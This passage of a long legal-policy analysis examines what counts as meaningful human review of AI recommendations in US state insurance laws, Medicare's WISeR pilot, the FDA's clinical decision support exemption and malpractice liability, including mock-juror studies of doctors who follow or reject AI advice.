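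- The recommendation determined the result, so that she would have approved the same request if the software had proposed approval. On this reading, the insurer probably breaks the law, but a court would have to work out what she would have done.

Iowa also requires the clinician who hears an appeal to consider relevant medical records, but it doesn't expressly require this of the clinician who makes the first decision. A court could treat the difference as deliberate, which would help the insurer.

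Georgia's law is the easiest for the reviewer to satisfy. She is a clinical peer, and she participates, as the law requires. The software may not "supersede" her judgment, but it is hard to say that it did when she never formed one. An earlier version of the bill would have banned AI from being the "sole basis" of a denial. Lawmakers removed those words from the operative text, but the act's introductory title still describes such a ban. A judge could use the title to interpret "participates" more strictly, or could conclude that lawmakers considered the stricter rule and rejected it.

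Georgia has a better safeguard in a different law, the Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 197* (2025), which bars a denial until someone has made an effort to discuss the patient's care with the treating provider. A phone call leaves the same kind of evidence as Uber's interview with the fourth driver. But the law requires only an effort, so a clerk could leave a message while the doctor still spends five seconds on each file.

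### Why "independent medical judgment" is still vague

A two-minute review is harder to judge than a five-second one. Suppose the doctor spends two minutes on a request, reads the software's summary and the latest clinic note, and agrees with the proposed denial. She has reviewed the request individually and hasn't relied solely on the software. Whether she exercised independent medical judgment depends on what "independent" means, and neither Arizona nor Utah defines it.

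The director fails if the required review means forming an opinion before seeing the recommendation, but passes if it means checking the recommendation against other evidence. It could also mean being free to disagree without losing a bonus or her job, in which case the court needs her employment records more than the patient's file. Arizona's wording doesn't support the first meaning, because it requires the director to review "the denial", so she seems to start from a proposed answer.

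When an insurer's coverage criteria are strict, a doctor's agreement with the software is also weak evidence of whether she reviewed the case independently. Suppose a plan covers a spinal implant only after six months of physiotherapy, and the patient has had four. The software and a careful doctor would both refuse it. Medical judgment matters if the notes show that physiotherapy was making the injury worse, and a court could reasonably ask whether the doctor had looked for anything like that. California takes a similar approach, since its law specifies what the doctor has to look at.

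California's words aren't completely precise either, because "considering" a history happens in the reviewer's head, even though "reviewing" it is mostly a matter of conduct. But the list gives a court several questions to answer before it has to decide whether the reviewer considered the history. If the doctor never opened the history and no summary of it was on her screen, she can't have considered it.

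The vaguer phrase is still defensible, because an insurer can satisfy a list mechanically, for instance by making the doctor click through three tabs before the "deny" button works. A requirement of independent judgment would let a court object to that design even though no legislature had foreseen it.

### What the insurer has to write down

None of the six laws expressly requires an insurer to record how long a reviewer spent on a request or which documents she opened. A regulator could presumably demand whatever logs exist, but the laws mostly require insurers to produce other information.

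Iowa's attestation covers the reviewer's specialty, training and board certifications, so it would be the same whether the doctor spent 20 minutes or five seconds on the file. The insurer must also leave out personally identifiable information, although the reviewer has to sign the accompanying reasons. Washington requires the credentials of the provider who "had clinical oversight over" the denial, but that provider need not be the person who read the file. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) notes that Washington's notice goes to both the patient and the provider, while Iowa's attestation goes only to the provider.

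Utah's insurers must report the average and median time between receiving a request and deciding it. These figures may show patients how long they'll wait, but they could mislead anyone trying to judge the quality of review. If a request sits in a queue for six days and a doctor then reviews it for five seconds, the insurer reports a decision time of six days.

Washington's insurers must report what percentage of denials were "aided by artificial intelligence". The law doesn't define "aided". If software sorted every request but drafted only one denial in 20, an insurer could argue for either 100% or 5%. Even a reliable figure wouldn't show how carefully people reviewed the requests, since careful and careless reviewers can both use AI.

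California's most useful requirement may be that the treating doctor be given a direct phone number for the clinician responsible for a denial. The doctor can call and ask why the clinician rejected the request. If the clinician can't remember it or explain her reasons, that is some evidence that her review wasn't meaningful, although an honest reviewer with hundreds of cases a week might struggle too.

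The penalties vary just as much. California's health plan regulator can impose one for each failure, so a plan whose doctor handles hundreds of files an hour could face many penalties. Iowa's commissioner can stop a company from reviewing claims, but only after finding a pattern or practice of breaches. Average review times, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds, can help a regulator show a pattern.

### California's definition of human involvement

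California has a second test, in privacy regulations that classify decisions much as Article 22A does in Britain. They apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition. The reviewer must:

- "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision";
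- "review and analyze the output" and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have "the authority to make or change the decision" based on that analysis.

The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). From then on, a business that uses automated decision technology for a significant decision must give notice and provide information about how the technology works. It must also offer an opt-out unless an exception applies. One exception covers businesses that offer an appeal to a human reviewer.

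The five-second doctor meets the first and third conditions but not the second, because she doesn't analyse other relevant information. All three are necessary, so her review doesn't count as human involvement. This would give the people affected the extra rights, but it wouldn't make her decisions unlawful under these regulations.

However, the regulations do little for patients whose insurance claims are denied. The agency removed "insurance" from its list of significant decisions to make the rules simpler for businesses. Decisions about healthcare services remain on the list, so the test is more relevant to a clinic that uses software to decide whom to treat.

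The agency also narrowed the definition of the technology. An earlier draft covered software that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which might have included a risk score that a doctor considered carefully. Under the final version, a business can avoid these duties by showing that a person was properly involved, so it has more reason to argue about what the person did. Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision Making Technology Regulations* notes that the agency defined "substantially replace" but did not define "replace" by itself, so even proving the person's involvement may not be enough.

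### Medicare's promise that clinicians decide

In Medicare Advantage, the programme at issue in the UnitedHealth suit, federal rules already require a physician or other professional with relevant expertise to review a decision before the insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. Rules that took effect in 2024 also require the insurer to base the decision on information including the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Crowell & Moring summarises the rules as meaning that AI should not be the sole basis for a denial. The list resembles California's, so a doctor who spends five seconds on a file would struggle to comply, but the rule regulates what the insurer bases its decision on more than how the reviewer handles each file.

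Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorisation, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the pilot, technology companies use AI to help assess requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators.

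CMS promises on its website that licensed clinicians determine all recommendations for non-payment. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes their task a little differently, requiring a licensed clinician or clinical reviewer to conduct a medical review of every refusal "to confirm the request does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". Confirming an answer involves less than determining it, and the document doesn't specify what the reviewer must read or how long the review should take.

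The companies also have a financial interest in refusals because CMS pays them a share of the savings from requests and claims they refuse. A clinician who overrules the software's recommendation to refuse therefore costs their employer money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, alleges that the share can reach 20%. At that rate, a company could earn up to about $2,000, before CMS's adjustments, for refusing a treatment that typically costs Medicare $10,000 in the region.

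CMS has tried to counter this incentive. It audits decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate ones, and pays only once per patient for each treatment. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can ask to speak to another clinician. The company also loses its payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. But a formal appeal is possible only after the provider has performed the treatment and submitted a claim (DLA Piper, 2026). A patient who gives up on the treatment therefore can't appeal, and the company keeps its payment.

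The best-known evidence on how WISeR has worked comes from Texas, and it is ambiguous. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests there were approved on first submission, and that this rose to 84% after review. So about 58% of the requests that failed at first were later approved.

These figures could reflect well or badly on the clinicians, depending on when they saw the 38 requests. If the software decided first and a clinician then considered each proposed refusal, the clinicians overruled it more than half the time and were not simply approving its decisions. If clinicians had already confirmed the 38 refusals, and the 22 succeeded only after providers resubmitted them, the first review looks much worse, though it might still have been reasonable if the original requests lacked documents. Crowell & Moring, summarising EFF's complaint,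 attributes the rise to human review of the AI's denials, while PYMNTS's phrase "first submission" fits the second account better.

EFF also compares the Texas figures with Medicare Advantage's approval rate of about 92%. The comparison isn't very fair to WISeR, because CMS chose treatments that it suspected were often unnecessary. One would expect a lower approval rate if it chose well.

EFF doubts that a clinician's sign-off is enough protection, because research shows that AI recommendations often influence people's decisions. In January 2026 it asked CMS for records on the pilot's design, safeguards and performance, and in March it sued to get them. The records could settle what the Texas percentages mean if they show the software's first recommendation, the clinician's decision and any later resubmission separately. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*,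 from Senator Cantwell's office, presents data from 16 hospitals in Washington state showing longer waits for patients. Delays are a real problem, but they can result from careful review as well as from a bad process.

### Why state laws miss many employer plans

State laws reach only some of the Americans who get health cover through work. ERISA, the benefits law at issue in the Cigna suit, overrides state laws that "relate to" employer plans, except those that regulate insurance. A state can therefore regulate a policy that an employer buys from an insurer. But most workers with employer cover are in self-insured plans, which are especially common among large employers. In these plans, the employer pays the medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process claims. ERISA doesn't let a state treat such a plan as an insurance company, so the exception doesn't apply.

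A reviewer's legal duties can therefore change from one file to the next. Suppose a doctor in California denies two identical requests in ten seconds. The first patient's employer bought an insurance policy, so SB 1120 applies and the doctor probably broke it. The second patient's employer is self-insured, so ERISA probably blocks the state law. Federal rules require a self-insured plan to consult a suitable health professional if the patient appeals a denial based on medical judgment, but they don't impose California's requirements on the first decision. Some states acknowledge this limit in the law itself, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists one law that expressly excludes self-insured ERISA plans.

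ERISA also limits what a patient can recover. If her plan wrongly refuses a $5,000 scan, she can sue for the benefit and perhaps her legal costs. If her cancer grew while she waited, she generally can't get damages from the plan for that harm, and ERISA usually blocks a state claim for them too. A plan that loses such a case may therefore pay little more than the price of the scan, so it has little incentive to improve its reviews.

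Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, proposes to avoid some of these problems by regulating the software instead of the insurer. Her article, *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*, appeared online in May 2026. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes Oliva's model Algorithm Validation Act, which borrows from the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for high-risk medical devices. A company that sells coverage software would have to validate it before use, keep monitoring it afterwards, and disclose enough for patients to appeal. Specialised state offices, staffed by data scientists and health researchers among others, would enforce the law, and individuals could sue.

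Oliva argues that ERISA has never displaced general product safety laws, even when an employer plan buys the product, so the same duties could apply to software used by self-insured plans. She concedes that courts might disagree, because the case law on what ERISA overrides is notoriously unsettled. If they do, she argues, the act would still cover public employees' plans, church plans, Medicaid insurers, Medicare Advantage and employers that buy insurance.

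Medicare Advantage may not belong on that list, because Medicare law also overrides state law, as the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case found. A state would also find it harder to argue that it was regulating an ordinary product, rather than the way a plan decides claims, when the insurer built the software itself, as Cigna did with PXDX.

Oliva's proposal would reduce the harm from a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends, because the software would make fewer mistakes. It wouldn't show whether anyone had considered a particular patient's request. A tool that is right 95% of the time would still be wrong about 50 patients in every 1,000, and the reviewer who would have to catch those mistakes would have good reason to trust the tool.

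## The medical device rule on independently reviewing a recommendation's basis

American medical device law has its own review test, which applies to the software before any patient's case comes up. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment normally counts as a medical device, so its developer may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In December 2016, Congress exempted some of this software through the 21st Century Cures Act. The exemption, now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, depends largely on whether a health professional can "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations.

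### The four conditions

Software has to meet all four conditions, which the agency explains in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance:

1. It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose must be to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
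3. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients directly is still a device.
4. Its purpose must be to enable the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, "so that it is not the intent" that she "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

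The first condition excludes many well-known medical AI tools from the exemption. The software that gives the hospital doctor her 100 scan recommendations analyses images, so it is a device however clearly it explains its recommendations. The government can also withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The fourth condition concerns what the software is for, and it doesn't require the doctor to review anything. It seems stricter than the state insurance laws that forbid only "sole" reliance on AI, but those laws regulate what happens to a request for care.

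### What the software has to show

The FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information to meet the fourth condition. Its guidance isn't binding, and a developer may use another method that makes independent review possible.

- **Purpose.** The software or its labelling should identify the intended use, users and patients.
- **Inputs.** It should list the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it matters and how good the data must be.
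- **Development and testing.** It should describe in plain language the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the software suits her patients.
- **The individual patient.** The output should show relevant facts about the patient and anything that is missing or looks wrong, such as an absent test result.

Two examples from the FDA (2026) show how much detail the agency expects. In the first, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its use isn't urgent and its labelling explains its purpose, but it fails the fourth condition because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the patient's record, which variables mattered most, or how the training cases varied in breast density and ethnicity. The second tool, which ranks treatments for depression, fails because the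 doctor can't open the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or see which studies best match her patient.

These requirements are fairly precise, but they depend on doctors doing a lot of reading. If the depression tool relied on ten studies of 6,000 words each, a doctor reading 240 words a minute would need 250 minutes to read them. She could read them once and use what she learned for many patients, but she wouldn't reread them for each one.

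### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA (2022) interpreted the third condition strictly. Software failed if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, gave a risk score for a particular disease, or supported an urgent decision. The agency was concerned about automation bias, which it thought more likely when a doctor sees a single answer. *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that the final guidance exempted much less software than the 2019 draft. *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022), by the law firm King & Spalding, objects that the agency added conditions that aren't in the statute.

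According to KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), developers got around the rule on single answers by offering several options even when only one was clinically appropriate. This met the rule without requiring more judgment from doctors, since they could easily reject the obviously unsuitable options.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed this part of the test. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The same policy covers some risk scores. Such software is still legally a device, so the agency could tighten its policy without Congress. The new guidance also omits the earlier warning that a single answer makes automation bias more likely.

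The agency also now asks for less explanation of the algorithm. In 2022 it wanted a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations. It now wants a summary of the "general approach", and mentions logic and methods only as something the summary could include. But it has added that the description must be sufficient for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation, and that developers should avoid information overload by putting the most useful facts first, so a developer could no longer safely leave an important limitation deep in a long manual.

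Time pressure still counts against the software, but now mainly under the fourth condition. Both versions of the guidance say that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this condition because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The 2022 version also counted urgency under the third condition. The 2026 revision removed most of that language, and the National Law Review suspected that a remaining reference was an oversight. On January 29, the FDA deleted a reference to urgent decisions from the section on the third condition. It now considers urgency together with the software's level of automation under the fourth condition, which is a more logical place for urgency because a doctor with no time can't review even a well-explained recommendation.

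### A sepsis warning under both versions

Suppose a hospital tool searches patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and raises an alarm when it finds them. A bare version displays only "high risk of sepsis". A documented version also lists the test results the alarm is based on, shows that one blood test is missing, and links to studies of how often the alarm was right at other hospitals.

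Both are devices under either version of the guidance. The FDA uses nearly the same example. In 2022 it said such an alarm fails the third condition, and it now says the alarm fails "Criterion 3 or 4". Showing the inputs and evidence doesn't help, because a nurse who has to act immediately can't study them. If the tool used hourly heart-rate readings, it would probably fail the first condition too, because the agency treats repeated measurements as a pattern.

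The display makes a difference when the decision can wait. Suppose the developer also sells a score that estimates, when a patient goes home after surgery, her risk of sepsis over the next 90 days. The FDA doesn't discuss such a score, but its treatment of similar tools suggests these results:

| Tool | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Bare alarm | Device | Device |
| Documented alarm | Device | Device |
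| Bare 90-day score | Device, because it is a risk score and doesn't show its basis | Device, because it doesn't show its basis |
| Documented 90-day score | Device, because it is a risk score | Legally a device, but the FDA probably wouldn't enforce the rules |

The revision therefore helps only the documented 90-day score. It is less clear how the FDA would treat a score covering the next five days. The FDA accepts a score for future heart attacks and similar events but not one for the next 24 hours, and it doesn't say how short the period must be to count as urgent. It also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as urgent, without specifying a time frame.

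A widely used sepsis predictor from Epic, an electronic health records company, shows why the inputs matter. The law professor Nicholson Price (2022) reports in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* that the predictor performed very poorly. One possible reason is that its inputs included whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. A doctor who saw that input could have realised that the warning partly repeated a colleague's suspicion.

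The studies shown on the screen can be misleading even if the developer describes them accurately. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) reports that sepsis predictors became dramatically worse in 2020, when the pandemic changed who was in hospital. A doctor who checked the results of a 2019 study would have had no warning of this.

### Reviewable software and actual review

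The FDA's test is easier to apply than most of the others because it depends on whether the product makes review possible, not on whether anyone reviewed the recommendation. An inspector can settle most of it by looking at the screen and the labelling, without a log of each decision or the reviewer's account of her reasoning. One answer also covers every hospital that uses the same version of the software, whereas the Amsterdam court had to consider Uber's drivers one by one. The FDA can also apply the test before anyone has been harmed, so hindsight doesn't distort the result.

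However, the test gives the same result whether or not a hospital uses the software well. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches the clinical guidelines, and it meets the fourth condition. Suppose one hospital gives its doctors ten minutes to consider each list, while another expects them to confirm 100 lists in two hours, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The tool would be exempt at both hospitals.

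The FDA does consider time, but only the time it expects the intended user to have. In the kidney example, it simply states that the user should have enough time and training. It adds that some developers may need to test whether users can work with the software as intended. Such a test could show that doctors find and understand the information in a quiet room without showing that they look at it during a busy shift.

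This gap matters because the exemption replaces the agency's review with the doctor's. The developer of a software device may have to satisfy the FDA that it works, but if the software is exempt and the doctor approves its recommendations without reading them, perhaps nobody outside the company has checked them. A viewpoint article in *The Lancet*, summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), argues that human review of medical AI often becomes cursory approval because of time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. It is also uncertain how much explanations help clinicians who do read them.

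A hospital accused of rubber-stamping therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that its software was exempt, because the exemption would show only that its doctors were able to review the recommendations. Proof that a doctor couldn't see the basis for a recommendation would be more useful to a patient than the exemption would be to the hospital, since the doctor can't have reviewed a basis she couldn't see. Even then, she might have reached a sound judgment by examining the patient herself.

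### Price's case against relying on clinicians

In *An Incidental Standard for Medical AI*, Price (2026) calls the guidance a powerful quasi-standard for how people and AI should interact in medicine, even though its purpose is to tell developers what the FDA doesn't regulate. Some developers have designed their products around it. Price reported in 2022 that at least some had asked FDA officials how to keep enough human involvement to avoid the agency's review.

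In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) objects more broadly that regulators leave too much to individual clinicians. He divides the work of governing medical AI among national bodies such as the FDA, the hospital that adopts a tool, and the clinician who uses it on a patient. Clinicians have to catch whatever the others miss, and Price argues that they are poorly prepared to do so.

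In an interview with Michigan Law, he gave several reasons. Checking takes time that many clinicians don't have, they are prone to automation bias, and many trained before medical schools taught anything about AI. Often no suitable clinician is available. A tool that can do an ophthalmologist's job but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers is of little use to a clinic without one. The FDA's exemption doesn't require a specialist, because nurses and technologists count as health professionals too. But the agency expects the intended user to have enough training to assess the evidence, and a nurse in a small clinic may not.

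For now, Price wants hospitals to tell clinicians exactly what their job is, since checking a result for accuracy is different from explaining it kindly to a patient. Hospitals should also train clinicians and monitor how well they and the software perform together. In the long term, he would reduce the clinician's role. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants the FDA and medical organisations to test how AI performs with minimal oversight, so that it can work in places with little medical expertise. Experts would then audit random samples of its results.

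Those audits would have to be fairly large. If a tool makes a dangerous error in 1% of cases, an audit of 50 random cases has about a 60% chance of finding none (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). It would take about 300 cases to reduce that chance to 5%. An audit may also come too late to help the patient whose case contained the error.

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen give the best reply to Price. In a commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment*, they accept that clinicians often fail as checkers but blame the conditions in which they work. They say that a clinician protects patients only if she knows the system, has time to assess its results, has authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. Software that shows the basis for its recommendations can help her know the system, but the hospital has to provide the time and authority, which the FDA's test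 leaves out.

Price's alternative also depends on monitoring that barely exists. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares experts who monitor AI from a distance to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. Price himself writes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed and that oversight of its real-world use is minimal. He also cites a study of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, which found that performance was reported by sex for fewer than a third of them and by age for fewer than a quarter. Until testing and monitoring improve, a hurried doctor may be the only person who could notice that a tool is wrong about her patient.

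Price presents minimal oversight as a long-term aim, so he could accept much of this. The remaining disagreement is over whether hospitals will ever pay for the time careful review takes. If they won't, requiring a clinician's approval will mostly give patients false reassurance, and Price's plan looks better despite its gaps. His case is strongest where the alternative to unsupervised AI is no specialist care.

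Relying on random audits would raise problems under other laws. Under the British regulator's interpretation, every unaudited decision would count as solely automated. Liability rules generally assume that doctors exercise independent judgment when they use AI, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, so a hospital that stopped asking for that judgment would be taking a legal risk.

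## Malpractice claims against clinicians who use AI

A patient injured by AI-assisted care can sue the doctor for negligence. A court considers whether the doctor took reasonable care, which depends only partly on how she handled the AI's recommendation. Ordinary negligence law has no separate test of meaningful review.

### What the patient has to prove

The patient must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it by falling below the standard of care, and that the breach caused him harm. Duty is rarely in dispute between a doctor and her own patient. In England and the United States, the patient must normally prove breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not.

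Many claims over late diagnosis fail because the patient cannot prove that the delay caused the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because his chance had been below 50% even before the delay. Many American states would let such a patient recover some damages for the lost chance.

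Judges and jurors can't tell from a scan whether a competent radiologist would have seen a tumour, so they depend on expert witnesses. In the United States, each side hires its own experts and a lay jury usually decides between them. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that American law traditionally judges physicians by professional custom. Some states now judge them by what a reasonable physician would have done, whether or not most physicians do it.

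In England, a judge decides malpractice claims without a jury. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The patient in that case was seriously injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without relaxant drugs or restraints. He lost because doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use them. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the medical opinion must have a logical basis, so a judge can reject a practice that many doctors follow.

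If rubber-stamping became the custom among radiologists, a doctor accused of it could call colleagues to testify that they do the same. Under *Bolitho*, the judge could reject that defence because looking at a scan takes a minute or two and a missed tumour can kill. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), in which an English court reasoned this way. A family doctor had failed to send a man with a head injury back to hospital, and the court found that indefensible because even a small risk of serious harm justified a referral.

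In the English case *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), a pathologist examined a biopsy and failed to recognise a malignant melanoma. The judge doubted that the *Bolam* test suits such cases, because the pathologist wasn't choosing between two accepted treatments. He considered himself bound to apply it, but still found her negligent.

### Right and wrong recommendations

The doctor's legal risk depends on whether the recommendation was right and whether she followed it.

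| | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Low risk, because the patient gets the right diagnosis | High risk, because the patient's lawyer can show that the correct answer was on her screen |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Substantial risk, depending on whether a competent doctor would have noticed the error | Low risk, because she has protected the patient from the error |

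The table fits diagnosis better than treatment, because a sensible treatment can still end badly. It also shows that doctors get little legal credit for good review. A doctor who corrects 50 wrong recommendations prevents 50 possible lawsuits, but when a patient sues over the one she missed, the court won't hear about the ones she corrected.

A doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may have had good reason. In Berz's example, 1% of a group of women have cancer, and a mammogram detects 90% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy women. If software performed equally well on 1,000 such women, it would flag nine of the ten with cancer and about 89 of the 990 without it, so roughly nine in ten flags would be false alarms. A radiologist who examined a flagged scan and dismissed the warning would often be right. But jurors would see only a woman whose cancer the software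 had found and whose radiologist had dismissed the warning.

### What meaningful review would add

Suppose software reads a man's chest scan and reports no suspicious lesions. The radiologist agrees. Fourteen months later, another hospital diagnoses lung cancer, and experts find a 9 mm lesion on the original scan. If he sues, a court could treat meaningful review as a separate duty, as evidence of care or as a defence.

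The patient would rarely win compensation through a separate duty to look at the scan, because he would still have to prove causation. If only 30 of 100 competent radiologists would have spotted the lesion, he would probably fail. If 80 would have spotted it, his chances would be much better, but he would probably also win under ordinary negligence, because a competent radiologist doesn't report on a scan she hasn't looked at.

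The separate statutory duty would matter more if approving all-clears unread became normal. *Bolam* might then protect the radiologist unless the judge was willing to find the whole profession's practice illogical. The duty would remove that argument, and a regulator could enforce it before anyone was hurt.

Treating review as evidence would require less change. An imaging system can record when the radiologist opened the scan, which images she displayed and whether she compared them with an earlier scan. If she spent four minutes going through every image, the log would help her argue that a careful colleague could have made the same error. If she closed the file after five seconds, the log would be strong evidence of breach. Neither log would decide the case alone. The four-minute reading could still be negligent if nearly any competent radiologist would have seen the missed lesion, and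 a patient could not prove that the five-second reading caused harm if hardly any competent radiologist would have seen it.

If meaningful review were a defence, it would protect the radiologist even if the lesion was obvious. Doctors have been asking for a shield against liability for AI mistakes (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Some proposed safe harbours would depend on how the doctor reviewed the recommendation. The man with lung cancer could then lose a claim he would win today, and he would bear the cost of an error he couldn't have prevented unless the hospital or the software company paid.

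If meaningful review were a defence, the vagueness of "meaningful" would also matter much more, because the whole case could depend on whether a two-minute review met the definition. If review is only evidence, the court doesn't have to decide whether it was meaningful. The judge can treat two minutes as better than five seconds and worse than four minutes, and weigh that alongside how visible the lesion was. Treating review as evidence seems the best use of the concept in malpractice claims.

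### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Few malpractice suits reach a jury, but lawyers settle the rest partly by predicting what a jury would do. Researchers have therefore tested how members of the public judge doctors who use AI.

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues gave about 2,000 American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the chosen dose harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

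In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups. German courts usually appoint their own medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case, so the researchers asked German physicians to act as experts. The table gives the average ratings after exclusions. Its last column shows how much higher the average rating was when the doctor accepted the advice.

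| Group | Usual dose advised, accepted | Unusual dose advised, accepted | Unusual dose advised, rejected | Usual dose advised, rejected | Gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 | 1.2 |
| 1,202 US adults, later study | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 | 0.4 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 | 0.2 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 | 0.5 |

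All four groups were harshest on the doctor who rejected advice to give the usual dose and so went against both the software and normal practice. Rejecting a recommendation to give the unusual dose didn't clearly protect her, even though it meant she was giving standard care.

The original pattern has held up over time, as Tacconelli and colleagues conclude, but among Americans the advantage of accepting the advice fell to about a third of its earlier size. Every average in the later study was above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so even the least popular decision seemed fairly reasonable to most groups. These ratings suggest which doctors face more risk, but not how many would lose a malpractice case.

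The chemotherapy story also leaves out how carefully the doctor considered the advice. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues studied cases closer to the chest scan case in a 2025 NEJM AI study. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public considered two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

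In the brain bleed case, the share who sided with the patient was:

- just over 56% when the story didn't mention AI;
- 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too;
- about a third when the AI had missed it and participants learned how often its all-clears were wrong;
- nearly 75% when the AI had found the bleed.

Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave the radiologist little protection by itself. A difference of six points could easily be chance with five groups of roughly 260 people. Disagreeing with a correct AI hurt her much more. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported the same concern in November.

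The error rate that helped the radiologist is the false omission rate, the share of the software's all-clears that are wrong. It can be misleading. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the software finds ten of them, with no false alarms. Ten of its 990 all-clears are wrong, a false omission rate of about 1%, yet it has missed half the bleeds. A juror who heard only the false omission rate might think the radiologist had every reason to trust the software, so the patient's lawyer should make sure the jury also hears the share of bleeds it missed.

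These results conflict with other laws' standards for reviewers. Under data protection law, records of a reviewer disagreeing with the software help to show that a person made the decisions, but in a malpractice suit, a disagreement that proved wrong may be the best evidence against the reviewer. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests and suffer anxiety as a result.

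### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist may be able to reduce this penalty by reading the scan before she sees the software's answer. Bernstein's team tested this in a March 2026 study in Nature Health, again using a brain bleed that the AI found. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, one group of participants learned that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, and the other group learned that she had looked both before and after the flag. She missed the bleed in both versions.

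AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of the 142 participants who read about the single look sided with the patient (74.7%), compared with 74 of the 140 who read about the two looks (52.9%). The difference is probably not due to chance, but with samples this small, its true size could plausibly be anything from about 11 to 33 percentage points. The 52.9% figure is close to the earlier study's result for radiologists who didn't use AI.

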